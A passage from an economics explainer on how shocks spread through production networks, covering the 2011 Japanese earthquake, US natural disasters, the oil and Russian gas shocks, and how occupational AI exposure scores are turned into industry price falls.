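The same earthquake disrupted factories in the United States. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, used confidential customs and Census records to follow the American affiliates of Japanese companies month by month. Inputs from Japan made up about 22% of these affiliates' costs, compared with 1% for other firms. The records don't include monthly output, so the researchers estimated it from each firm's exports to Canada and Mexico, which they could check against actual production for car plants. Two months after the earthquake, these exports were 53% below trend for the affiliates as a group, and production at Japanese-owned car plants was 59% below trend.

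The affiliates' output fell by about the same percentage as their imported inputs. Imported inputs from all countries made up roughly a third of their costs, so a first-order estimate would have put the fall in output at about a third of the fall in imports. The larger actual fall suggests that the factories could hardly replace the missing parts.

The affiliates didn't cut their American workforce significantly. They had the staff and machines to produce more, but lacked the parts. This helps rule out another explanation for the one-for-one fall, because a firm that responds to a shortage by shrinking everything in proportion would show the same fall, however easily it could have substituted.

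Boehm and colleagues use a fuller model of production to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and of 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's labour and capital. For firms without a Japanese parent, the first elasticity is 0.4 to 0.6. The 0.03 estimate is imprecise, as Carvalho and colleagues note that the confidence intervals for this elasticity reach 0.67 in the revised 2019 version of the paper.

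The two studies' estimates of how easily firms replace one input with another, 0.2 and 1.2, probably differ in large part because they cover different lengths of time. The American estimates cover the six months after the disaster, while the Japanese ones use annual sales, by which time some firms had found alternatives. According to a summary of an early version of the Japanese study by Carvalho and colleagues, firms with partners in the disaster area tended to start trading with new partners. The affiliates in the American study may also have found it harder to replace inputs because they bought mostly from their own parent companies, which presumably made parts to order.

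In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) tested whether shocks spread because inputs are custom-made. They gathered data on major natural disasters in the United States over 30 years and matched suppliers to customers using an accounting rule that requires listed companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. After a disaster struck a supplier, its customers' sales growth dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points. The customers didn't make up the lost sales later, and their shares lost about 1% of their value.

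The researchers then sorted suppliers by how hard they would be to replace, based on whether their goods are of a standard kind traded on exchanges, how much they spend on research, and how many patents they hold. On each measure, customers suffered significantly only when the disaster struck a hard-to-replace supplier. In these cases, the customers' other, unaffected suppliers also lost sales, because a factory that lacks one part stops ordering the rest.

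For every dollar of sales that suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. This isn't a GDP multiplier, because a customer's lost sales include the value of materials it would have bought from other firms, so adding up sales counts some losses more than once. The sample includes only suppliers with at least one very large customer, which may make the customers unusually dependent on them.

### What an industry table leaves out

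The Japanese study compares firms within the same industry, so all the effects in the table of steps above are differences that industry data average away. An economist with only an industry table would have to treat the two machine makers in Osaka as equally exposed to the disaster, because the table has a single column for their industry.

Averaging can also give the wrong total. Suppose ten equally large chipmakers supply two equally large carmakers, and a fire closes one of the chipmakers. In the industry data, chip output falls by 10%. If cars need chips in fixed proportions, a model of the two industries predicts that car output will also fall by 10%. But with the same industry table, car output would fall by 50% if the closed factory was the only maker of a chip that one carmaker puts in every vehicle, because that carmaker would have to stop production. Car output might not fall at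 all if all ten factories make the same chip and have spare capacity.

Geography raises a similar problem. *Partial Identification of Spatial Production Networks* (Luo, Tsang and Yang, 2026) examines how much can be learned from public American data about which states supply which others. Researchers who lack this information often assume that buyers everywhere buy from each state in proportion to its share of the industry. On that assumption, about 3% of shipments would stay within a state, but the average in the government's freight survey is 51%. Even with the survey, Luo and colleagues could determine which state was more exposed to a shock on the Gulf coast in only 0.6% of all pairs. Much of the uncertainty comes from services such as finance and consulting, which a freight survey doesn't cover.

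They also prove that the missing links don't matter for a shock that affects an industry equally everywhere. If all accountants become 10% more productive, the calculation gives the same result whether a factory in Ohio hires its accountants in Ohio or in Texas. An industry table is therefore much better suited to a general gain in AI capability than to an earthquake, provided the whole industry adopts the technology at about the same time. If some accounting firms adopt it years before others, the factory's savings depend on which firm it uses, which the table doesn't record.

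National tables also appear late, often three years or more after the year they describe, according to *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks* (Liu and Lin, 2026). To measure how quickly the tables go out of date, Liu and Lin removed differences in industry size and looked only at the pattern of who supplies whom. In 25 countries with a table every year, the latest table misplaced 6.6% of this pattern after one year, 14.7% after five and 21.2% after ten. These figures exclude several industries, including machinery and motor vehicles.

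Some recent tables are partly estimates. In the international tables from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, American construction firms bought less than 0.1% of their domestic inputs from one another in every year from 1997 to 2021, then 15% in 2022. Liu and Lin found that the OECD had no national table for the United States in 2022, and that its American figures for that year closely resemble those for Finland and Australia. An economist looking for early effects of AI in such data could easily mistake a change in how the figures were estimated for a real economic change.

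### Losing an input and getting a cheaper one

The earthquake removed inputs that firms were already using, whereas an improvement in AI makes an input cheaper or better. A low elasticity of substitution has very different consequences in the two cases. Suppose a carmaker needs one engine controller per car, and controllers make up 2% of its costs. If half the controllers fail to arrive, it builds half as many cars, but if their price halves, its costs fall by 1%. A first-order estimate gives 1% in both cases, which is right for the price cut but fifty times too small for the shortage. Applying the $2.40 from American disasters to productivity gains from AI would therefore be a mistake.

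The disaster studies are more useful for estimating what happens when firms lose an AI service they depend on. In a VoxEU column, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that their results extend to other trouble at individual firms, such as strikes. An outage at a cloud provider or the sudden withdrawal of a model seems similar enough, and their finding about specific inputs suggests that customers would suffer most where the service is hard to replace. A company that uses a model to draft emails can switch to another the same day, but one that has tested a medical device with a particular model, and obtained approval for that combination, is more like the American factories that were waiting for Japanese parts.

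Firms can guard against a shortage of parts by keeping some in stock. Hamid, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *A differentiable model of supply-chain shocks*, point out that models which only compare the economy before and after a shock leave out these inventories. In their simulation, firms keep producing until their stocks of some input run down. A bank can't store next month's answers from a fraud-detection model the way a carmaker can store a month's supply of controllers, so an AI outage may affect customers sooner than a broken supply chain would.

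A factory that runs out of parts has to react within days, but it can ignore a better AI model for years. The Leontief inverse shows where a saving goes once a firm has made it and passed it on in its prices, but not when either step will happen. To estimate the timing, economists need evidence on how firms learn to use the technology, and some of that learning doesn't follow purchases.

### Know-how that moves with people

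Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied whether companies benefit from AI work done at the firms they hire from. They searched 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related keywords, found about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced their moves between employers. For each of 3,502 listed companies, they calculated the share of staff who worked on AI at the firms from which it had hired AI workers over the previous five years. They then tested whether companies that hired from more AI-intensive firms sold more, controlling for their own materials, capital, AI staff and other staff.

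A company whose sources were twice as AI-intensive had sales about 0.35% higher with the same inputs, based on an estimated elasticity of about 0.005. AI workers were only 0.2% of the workforce, however. Earlier studies found an effect four to six times as large for information technology workers in general, who were about 2% of the workforce. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI effect is two to three times as large relative to the number of workers, though their rounded figures imply 1.7 to 2.5 times.

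The causal claim is less secure because successful companies may find it easier to recruit from leading AI employers. To address this, the researchers used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce noncompete agreements. These differences affect who can move, for reasons unrelated to the hiring company's success. The effect remained positive, but the estimates grew so much that the researchers interpret only their sign.

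They also report that the benefit comes mainly from hiring from "flat" organisations, which have few layers of management. But they measure flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of layers, and recognise at most 12 layers. A company with 100,000 employees therefore appears much flatter than one with 1,000, almost whatever its structure. The result may only mean that it helps to hire from large employers.

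Because the data end in 2023, they mostly describe companies that hired specialists to build machine-learning systems. A hospital can now subscribe to a general-purpose model instead, and an input-output table records the payment as a purchase from a software or information company. The table doesn't record what the hospital's new recruits already know, advice that a supplier gives along with its product, or free software. When a data scientist leaves a bank for a hospital chain, the table shows only a slight fall in total wages in banking and a slight rise in health care. A production-network model would pass the benefits of the bank's AI work on to the bank's customers but miss the hospital chain, which may buy almost nothing from banks.

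## Oil in the 1970s and Russian gas in 2022: when an industry's size misleads

Walmart and the American electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Under Hulten's theorem, a 10% fall in productivity at either would lower GDP by about 0.4%. That seems plausible for Walmart, whose customers can shop elsewhere, but much too low for electricity, which almost every business needs. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) start from this comparison in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. They keep Hulten's theorem as the estimate for small shocks and add a correction for large ones.

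### How the Domar weight changes

Write λ for an industry's Domar weight before the shock and a for the change in its productivity, in logarithms. Their formula is

change in log GDP ≈ λa + ½ (dλ/da) a².

The first term is Hulten's estimate. In the second, dλ/da measures how much the Domar weight changes as the industry's productivity changes.

The second term is needed because an industry's weight can change during a large loss. If the loss is divided into a hundred small ones, Hulten's theorem gives the effect of each on GDP, using the industry's weight at that moment. If the weight rises from 4% to 8% as the losses accumulate, the last small loss lowers GDP by twice as much as the first, so 6% is a better weight for the whole loss than 4%. The formula amounts to using the average of the weights before and after the shock.

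When inputs are complements, an industry's weight falls after a gain, as with business services in the three-industry economy, and rises after a loss. If electricity output falls by 10%, buyers bid up the price so much that they spend more in total on less electricity. Complementarity therefore makes losses larger than the first-order estimate and gains smaller. If buyers can easily switch to something else, both effects reverse.

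The change in the weight also depends on whether workers can move. Baqaee and Farhi solve a simple economy exactly, in which industries use only labour and sell only to final users. For an industry with a weight of 4%, their solution gives these changes in GDP, in per cent:

| Elasticity of substitution | Productivity halves, workers stay | Productivity doubles, workers stay | Productivity halves, workers move | Productivity doubles, workers move |
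|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.7 | +2.8 | −2.7 | +2.8 |
| 0.5 | −3.8 | +2.0 | −3.2 | +2.4 |
| 0.1 | −28.9 | +0.5 | −3.7 | +2.1 |

With an elasticity of 0.1, halving one small industry's productivity reduces GDP by more than a quarter if workers can't change industries, but by less than 4% if they can move into that industry.

Baqaee and Farhi also simulate the US economy with industry data. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.9 between the goods that households buy, 0.5 between a firm's purchased inputs and its labour and capital, and almost zero between different purchased inputs. In this model, a large loss of productivity in oil and gas does far more damage than the same loss in retail trade, which has a similar Domar weight. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas, and the oil and gas industry buys relatively little from other producers, so extra supplies from them can do little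 to offset the loss.

Because losses outweigh gains of the same size, volatility alone lowers average output in these simulations, by about 0.2% when shocks are as large as a typical year's and by 1.3% when they are as large as a typical four-year change. These figures come from the version in which workers can't move. Baqaee and Farhi prefer this version because its Domar weights fluctuate about as much as those in the data. They acknowledge that their calibration attributes all of this movement to productivity, although the weights also change with what people want to buy.

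### The oil shocks of the 1970s

Between 1972 and 1974 the oil exporters' cartel OPEC pushed the price of crude oil from $3.50 to $11 a barrel. The Iranian revolution, the Iran-Iraq war and a second round of production cuts raised it to a peak of $37 in 1980. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979.

Since both Domar weights are known, Baqaee and Farhi can calculate the second-order effect without assuming any elasticity. They treat oil as something countries simply have, so the shock is the shortfall in the quantity produced. By 1980 world production was 13% below its earlier trend. The two estimates of the effect on world output are

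first-order: 1.8% × (−13%) = −0.23%

second-order: ½ × (1.8% + 7.6%) × (−13%) = −0.61%.

The correction adds 0.38 percentage points and makes the loss 2.6 times as large. That ratio depends only on the two weights, so it would be the same for a shortfall of 5% or 20%. The size of the loss is much less certain. In a working paper with the same title, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) put the first-order effect at 0.7% and the second-order effect at 2.4%.

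Even the larger published estimate, a loss of 0.61% of world output over about seven years, is too small to explain the recessions of the period. The calculation leaves out changes in employment and investment, and Baqaee and Farhi expect that including them would increase the loss. It also attributes the whole rise in oil's share of spending to scarce supply, although growing demand for oil would have raised the share too.

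A forecaster in 1972 would have needed to know that oil's share was about to quadruple. Predicting that requires the elasticities, and very few economists have had to commit to a figure for them before such a shock.

### A forecast made in advance

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine economists published *What if?*, an estimate of what would happen to Germany if Russian energy imports stopped (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022). They judged that Germany could buy oil and coal elsewhere, but not enough gas, about 55% of which came from Russia. They assumed that extra imports would replace only a small part of the Russian gas and that power stations could burn coal instead. Households, factories and services would then have to manage with 30% less gas.

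They estimated the cost in two ways. The first used a production-network model of 40 countries and 30 industries, built on the work of Baqaee and Farhi. Energy studies suggest short-run elasticities of about 0.15 to 0.25. Even with lower values, the model gave a loss of only 0.2–0.3% of gross national expenditure (GNE), which is what a country's households, firms and government spend on consumption and investment. GNE is the better measure here because more expensive imports make a country poorer even if its production doesn't fall.

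The second was a deliberately pessimistic model with a single equation, in which the whole economy combines gas with everything else. Gas makes up about 1% of spending. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss was 2.3% of GNE. They rounded this up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out, and announced a range of 0.5% to 3% of GDP. (The later retrospective gives it as 1% to 3%.)

The single equation shows how much depends on the elasticity when it is close to zero:

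| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output if gas falls by 20% | Loss of output if gas falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0 | 20% | 30% |

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a retrospective on the debate, uses the case of a 20% shortfall to argue that even a very low elasticity is far better than none, since raising it from zero to 0.05 reduces the loss from 20% to 2.7%. But with the 30% shortfall that the forecast assumed, an elasticity of 0.05 gives a loss of 11%, nearly as large as the most alarming predictions of the time. Economists could not have determined from the data available in March 2022 whether the right figure was 0.05 or 0.1.

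Bachmann and colleagues got around this by asking what each elasticity implies for spending on gas. In the 11% case, gas would take up about 90% of all spending in Germany, which is absurd. Even in their own 2.3% case it would take up about 20%, which Moll and colleagues call unreasonably large. A more believable assumption was that the share would quadruple, from 1.2% to 4.8%. Averaging these two shares and multiplying by a 30% fall in imports, the same method as for oil, gives a loss of about 1%.

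The argument works only if the price decides who gets the gas. If the government had rationed gas instead, chemical plants could have closed while the price, and therefore the share, stayed low.

Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted far larger losses, of 6% to 12% of GDP, and the head of one industry-financed institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemicals company BASF, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. The German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

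### What happened

Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia reduced deliveries through the main pipeline from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. German GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022. It fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year and then barely changed over the first three quarters of 2023.

Moll and colleagues compare the period from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of the three previous years. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries, above all Norway, equalled 33% of earlier consumption, and Germans used 20% less gas. Together these exceeded the loss, and the surplus went into storage. Industry cut its consumption by 26%, and households and small businesses by 17%.

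Germany's most energy-intensive industries, which include chemicals, metals and paper, make up about a sixth of its industrial output. Their production fell by nearly 20%. Production in the rest of industry fell only slightly, though many people had expected the decline to spread from glass to bottles to medicines and on to hospitals. One reason it didn't is that customers bought gas-intensive goods abroad. BASF made much less ammonia at its main German site and used ammonia from its plants in other countries, including the United States, where gas was cheaper.

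This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero. If industry had been unable to replace any gas, its output would have fallen by about 26%. The forecasts of a 12% loss of GDP also look wrong. Moll and colleagues point out that these forecasts could be right only if the German economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

We can tell much less from the outcome about where in the range of 0.5% to 3% the true cost lay. Nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, and the recovery after the pandemic or weak export markets could easily account for a difference of one or two percentage points. GDP also leaves out part of the cost. German real wages fell sharply in 2022 even as GDP grew, because energy and much else had become more expensive.

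### How hard a test was it?

Germany's gas shortage was smaller than forecast, mainly because of replacement imports. Industry, households and small businesses together used about 22% less gas, compared with the assumed 30%. In the single-equation model with an elasticity of 0.1, the smaller shortage would reduce output by about 0.9% instead of 2.3%. Power stations used only 2% less gas than before, because many French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought had reduced hydropower.

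The replacement gas came at extremely high prices, since Europe had to outbid other buyers for shipments of liquefied gas. Other European countries also used less gas, which left more for Germany. But a worldwide shortage would leave nobody to buy from, so the German result can't show how the world economy would cope with one.

Mild weather also reduced the need for heating, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the saving, because Moll and colleagues still find a significant drop in household consumption after allowing for temperature. They cite another study, which estimated that total gas use in the second half of 2022 was 23% below the level expected for the weather.

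Government support complicates the comparison too. Germany paid each household a sum based on its past consumption instead of capping the price, which would have encouraged people to keep using gas. If a household used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, its bill would rise from €500 to €2,500. The scheme paid it €1,040 regardless of how much gas it now used, so it still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it cut. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, considers good policy the key to the result, because forecasts of this kind assume that people face the true price. The payments also supported household spending, so the GDP figures reflect both the gas shortage and the relief.

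Bachmann and colleagues assumed that the government and the central bank would prevent a fall in demand. Moll and colleagues now regard this as probably the biggest gap in the analysis. After earlier oil shocks, much of the damage came from households buying less of other things, especially cars. Two studies of the same gas shock that included such effects found losses of up to 3% and 3.4%.

Timing is the most disputed point. The forecast concerned an immediate stop, but Germany received Russian gas for five more months and used it to fill its stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that the country could have managed without this gas. Its stores were about 65% full at the end of the winter, and would have been about 25% full without the Russian gas delivered from April to August. This assumes that people would have used the same amount of gas and that an earlier stop would not have caused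 other changes, such as panic buying or early rationing. Moll and Schularick also helped make the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work.

The share of gas in German spending rose about fourfold, to around 4%, as in the 1% calculation. With the actual 20% fall in consumption, the formula gives a loss of about 0.6%. But some of the rise came in 2021, when Russia was already holding back deliveries, so the cutoff does not explain all of it.

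### Elasticities grow with time

A glassmaker needs some months to switch a gas furnace to oil, and at least one German glassmaker has done it. Over several years it can also buy an electric furnace, and its customers can change to plastic bottles or to a supplier in a country with cheap energy. Firms that have more time keep their existing options and gain new ones, so their response to a price change can only grow. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle.

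The energy studies that Bachmann and colleagues reviewed show the pattern clearly. They report how much demand falls when the price rises by 1%, which equals the elasticity of substitution if the price and quantity of other inputs don't change:

| Fuel | Within a year | After more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in general | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Natural gas | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Heating oil | 0.02 | 0.19 |

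An engineer who reports that a process can't run without gas may be right even when the elasticity for the whole economy is well above zero, because customers can buy from firms that use a different process or import the product. Moll and colleagues cite Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that firms with no ability to substitute can together form an economy with an elasticity of 1. They think this difference between individual firms and the economy explains why so many industry representatives expected a collapse, though they mention lobbying as another possibility.

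The most widely used American estimates for purchased inputs in general are those of Enghin Atalay (2017), who looked at how industries changed their spending on inputs when military spending moved prices, and found elasticities of substitution well below 1. In *Heterogeneity in Sectoral Production and the Macro Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, Gosselin (2025) notes that this method gives one figure for all industries and years, and instead estimates a separate elasticity between purchased inputs for each of 66 American industries in each year from 1997 to 2023. Inputs were complements in every industry and year, but to differing degrees. Applying the average elasticity to every industry would understate the damage from a severe shock to chemicals by 10%, because the industries that buy chemicals find them harder than average to replace.

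Nakano and Nishimura (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance*, divide the American economy more finely, into 174 industries. Their average elasticity is 0.49, and 86% of the industries are below 1. But about 14% of the estimates are zero or negative. A negative elasticity would mean that firms buy relatively more of an input when its relative price rises, so these estimates probably reflect noisy data. They calculate that ordinary ups and downs in industries lower aggregate productivity by 2.3% a year on average, about ten times the annual loss from nonlinearity in Baqaee and Farhi's simulations. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, since similar reasoning produces such different results.

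Most of these estimates come from changes over a year or so. Alessandra Peter and Cian Ruane studied Indian manufacturing plants in the years after India cut its tariffs and found that materials were substitutes in the long run, with an elasticity above 1. The length of time need not explain the whole gap, since Indian factories in the 1990s may differ from American industries today. But it does explain part of the gap in the energy studies, and it fits the difference between the two estimates for the Japanese earthquake.

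### Large gains in a few industries

Suppose AI makes an industry with a Domar weight of 4% ten times as productive, and workers have time to change industries. In the simple labour-only economy, GDP rises by 5.7% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 9.6% if it is 1, and by 36% if it is 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the industry's product becomes so cheap that the industry shrinks as a share of spending, and workers leave for industries that AI has improved less. With an elasticity of 2, buyers switch to the cheaper product and the industry grows.

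A forecaster who applies an elasticity estimated from annual data to twenty years of AI progress may therefore get even the sign of the correction wrong. The evidence for complementarity is strongest over a year or two, when firms are still learning to use AI and the gains are probably modest.

For gains this large, the second-order formula can fail. If workers stay where they are and the elasticity is 0.5, a tenfold gain raises GDP by 3.7%, but the formula gives a fall of about 1% because its squared term outgrows the first-order term. The formula suits shocks like the oil shortage, but a tenfold gain requires a full model.

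The asymmetry also differs between industries and firms. Baqaee and Farhi note that the products of different industries are mostly complements, while the products of firms within an industry are mostly substitutes. If AI makes one law firm much more productive, it can take clients from its rivals, and the gain to GDP exceeds the first-order estimate. If AI does the same for every law firm, the firms have to find new demand for legal work, and the gain is smaller than the estimate.

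Complementarity reduces the gain only when some industries improve more than others. In an economy of 25 such industries, each with a weight of 4%, an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who can move between industries, doubling productivity in one industry raises GDP by 2.4%. Twenty-five gains of that size would compound to about 80%. Doubling productivity in all 25 together raises GDP by 100%, because no industry lags behind the others and relative prices don't change. A forecaster therefore needs to know how unevenly AI raises productivity across industries to work out how much to subtract for complementarity.

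## Occupational exposure scores: turning AI capability into industry shocks

To estimate how unevenly AI will raise productivity, economists start from exposure scores, which measure how much of each occupation's work AI could do or speed up. These scores supply b_i, the industry response that the earlier formula for a capability gain multiplied by the improvement c.

### Scoring nineteen thousand tasks

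Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored the tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations. It lists 19,265 tasks, from cashing checks for casino patrons to operating a ventilator. For each one, raters judged whether a worker of average skill could finish it in half the time or less with the help of a language model, without any loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They had to imagine a text-only model that could take in 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year. They chose between these labels:

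- E0: the model can't halve the time. Most physical and face-to-face work belongs here.
- E1: the model alone can halve it, as with translating a letter or summarising a report.
- E2: the model can halve it only with extra software, such as a tool that searches a company's own files.

A further label, E3, covers tasks that also need image capabilities, but the researchers merged it with E2 in their analysis.

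They labelled the clearly physical activities themselves and gave most of the rest to contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. These contractors knew the models much better than the jobs, and mostly couldn't see which occupation an activity belonged to. Casino cashiers and online merchants both carry out "financial transactions", for example. GPT-4 then rated all the tasks again with a slightly reworded rubric.

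The study turns the labels into three scores. α is the share of an occupation's tasks labelled E1, β adds the E2 share at half weight, and ζ adds it in full. In the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 on α, 0.30 on β and 0.46 on ζ. The best-known result, that 19% of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, uses β. In the human ratings, the share is about 3% on α and 49% on ζ. The half weight in β allows for the investment that the extra software would require, but the researchers chose it without data on its cost.

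People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed (E1) in 80.8% of cases, not much more than the roughly 75% expected by chance, given that each applied the label to about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22, which implies that GPT-4's labels matched about a third of people's E1 labels. The correlation was 0.65 on the broader question of whether AI could help at all, with or without extra software.

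### From tasks to industries

Eloundou and colleagues calculate an occupation's exposure by averaging the exposure of its tasks, counting those that O\*NET calls "core" twice as much as "supplemental" ones. They don't measure how much time each task takes. Barbers come out as fairly exposed, presumably because booking and bookkeeping count for too much compared with cutting hair.

An industry's exposure score is also an average, taken over its occupations and weighted by each one's share of the industry's workers or wages. Suppose a law firm employs equal numbers of lawyers, who earn $150,000 and have a score of 0.6, and cleaners, who earn $30,000 and have a score of 0. The firm's exposure is 0.3 if we weight by workers and 0.5 if we weight by wages. A model of costs needs the wage-weighted figure, because the firm's savings come from its wage bill.

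Eloundou and colleagues weight exposure by employment, which probably understates the exposed share of wages, since well-paid jobs tend to score higher. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that white-collar workers make up 61% of US employment but earn 74% of wages. In India, they make up 14% of employment and earn 30% of wages.

Under employment weights, data processing, information services and hospitals are among the most exposed American industries, while manufacturing, farming and mining score low.

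### Abilities, patents and chat logs

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans start from human abilities, such as written comprehension, rather than a list of tasks. They surveyed people on how closely each ability relates to each of ten AI applications, and gave high scores to occupations that rely on the closely related abilities. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) repeats the calculation with language modelling alone, and the new scores correlate at 0.979 with the old ones. Since dropping nine of the ten applications hardly changes the scores, they probably reflect office work in general and are of little use for predicting what a particular advance in AI would do.

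Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions. An occupation scores high if verb-noun pairs common in the patents, such as "diagnose disease", also appear in the descriptions of its tasks. The scores therefore reflect what inventors were working on before 2020, well before today's language models.

Anthropic's measure, which Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory designed, uses records of what people ask its model Claude to do. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and has a β of at least 0.5 in the 2023 scores. Its score then ranges from 0.5, if people only use Claude as an assistant, to 1, if they hand over the whole task. Steele and Cruz (2026) compare seven exposure measures in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* and report that on Anthropic's, the average occupation scores 0.08 and the highest 0.73.

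A low score on this measure can mean that AI is no help, or that the workers use ChatGPT or a specialised legal service instead. The mix of users also changes over time. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares five waves of data on Claude's consumer service with the official forecasts of employment growth by occupation. In the first wave, from December 2024, the occupations that used Claude more had slightly better forecasts, though the difference was within the margin of error. In February 2026, the occupations that used it more had significantly worse forecasts. The paper used the same forecasts for every wave, so the reversal came entirely from changes in the usage data.

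### How well the scores agree

In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi of MIT published an exposure index that anyone can recalculate. They had seven freely downloadable models rate 18,796 combinations of task and occupation. They updated the rubric for AI that can browse the web and use office software, and gave the models news articles, research abstracts and details of each workplace. One version of the index averages the seven models' ratings, and another weights them to fit observed Claude use.

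Across occupations, the fitted version's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with the 2023 scores and a rank correlation of 0.91. Some scores still changed a lot. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Much of the agreement between exposure scores is about manual work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses three recent models to rate how far AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with feedback). Across occupations, the three sets of scores correlate at about 0.97 with one another and at 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 β. Excluding physical tasks lowers the correlation with β to between 0.38 and 0.43. Part of the drop may be a real difference between what AI can learn and what it could do in 2023. Even so, it suggests that sensible scores will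 all separate programmers from roofers but can easily differ on how programmers compare with accountants.

Mouchel and colleagues found the same weakness with a different method. Given two tasks that the 2023 scores count as feasible, one that people use Claude for and one that they don't, those scores identify the first about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The newer ratings do so 64% to 67% of the time. A production-network model that uses the 2023 scores as inputs should therefore be fairly reliable when comparing business services with construction, but much less reliable when comparing banking with advertising.

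*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) also finds that a rubric and a simulation-based measure agree less at high levels of exposure. Both associate at least moderate exposure with reading, writing and other language skills, but the occupations that the simulation rates as highly exposed require quite different skills from one another.

How many workers count as exposed depends heavily on the weight for tasks that need extra software. This table, from figures in Mouchel and colleagues, shows how many millions of Americans work in occupations with a score above 0.5:

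| Weight on tasks that need extra software or image capabilities | 2023 scores | 2026 index, simple average | 2026 index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The newer models classify more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did, but they classify only 12% to 24% as exposed if additional software is built, compared with GPT-4's 41%. Whether AI exposure has gone up or down since 2023 therefore depends on which row of the table we use.

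Scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and their average exposure scores differed 3.6-fold. With a different rubric, the three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gave similar averages of 29, 29 and 33 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### From exposed work to prices

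An exposure score is a share of tasks, while a production-network model needs a fall in costs. For each industry, the conversion is

direct fall in costs = exposed share of wages × adoption × saving on labour × wages as a share of costs.

Adoption is the share of exposed work for which firms use AI. The saving is the fraction of labour cost they save on that work.

In the three-industry economy, suppose that exposed work accounts for 20 billion of the 60 billion paid in wages in business services, 6 billion of the 50 billion in manufacturing and 6 billion of the 50 billion in care. Suppose also that firms use AI for 23% of this work and save 27% of the labour cost where they do. Daron Acemoglu uses these values in his estimate for the whole American economy. Firms then save an average of 0.23 × 0.27, or 6.21%, of exposed wages.

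| | Business services | Manufacturing | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of wages | 33.3% | 12% | 12% |
| Wages as a share of costs | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| Direct fall in costs | 1.24% | 0.19% | 0.37% |
| Fall in price after all rounds | 1.46% | 0.68% | 0.65% |

Manufacturing and care have the same exposed share of wages, but the direct saving in care is twice as large because wages make up twice as large a share of its costs.

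The last row comes from multiplying the direct savings by the Leontief inverse, on the assumption that wages stay the same and every firm passes its savings on. For manufactured goods the sum is

1.24 × 0.328 + 0.19 × 1.475 = 0.68.

Only 0.19 points of this gain come from manufacturers' own staff. Nearly three-quarters of it comes through inputs, mostly cheaper business services, with a little from the parts that manufacturers sell one another. Care gets well over half of its gain from its own staff, so its total gain is slightly smaller than manufacturing's even though its direct saving is twice as large. Ranking the three industries by direct savings alone would put manufacturing last.

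Adoption and the saving are the same in every industry in this example, so changing either would scale all the price falls together. The exposure scores and the input-output table determine how the price falls differ across industries. The size of the price falls is much less certain than those differences, because errors in exposure, adoption and the saving multiply. If each were 50% too high, the estimated price falls would be more than three times their correct size.

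The 27% saving is fairly optimistic. It means that workers produce 37% more per hour on the tasks where they use AI. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials but 15–30% in field experiments, and a 30% gain saves only 23% of the labour. Most of those experiments used models that are now out of date, so current savings could well be larger. Firms also have to pay for the AI, so the formula should use the saving that remains after subscriptions and computing costs.

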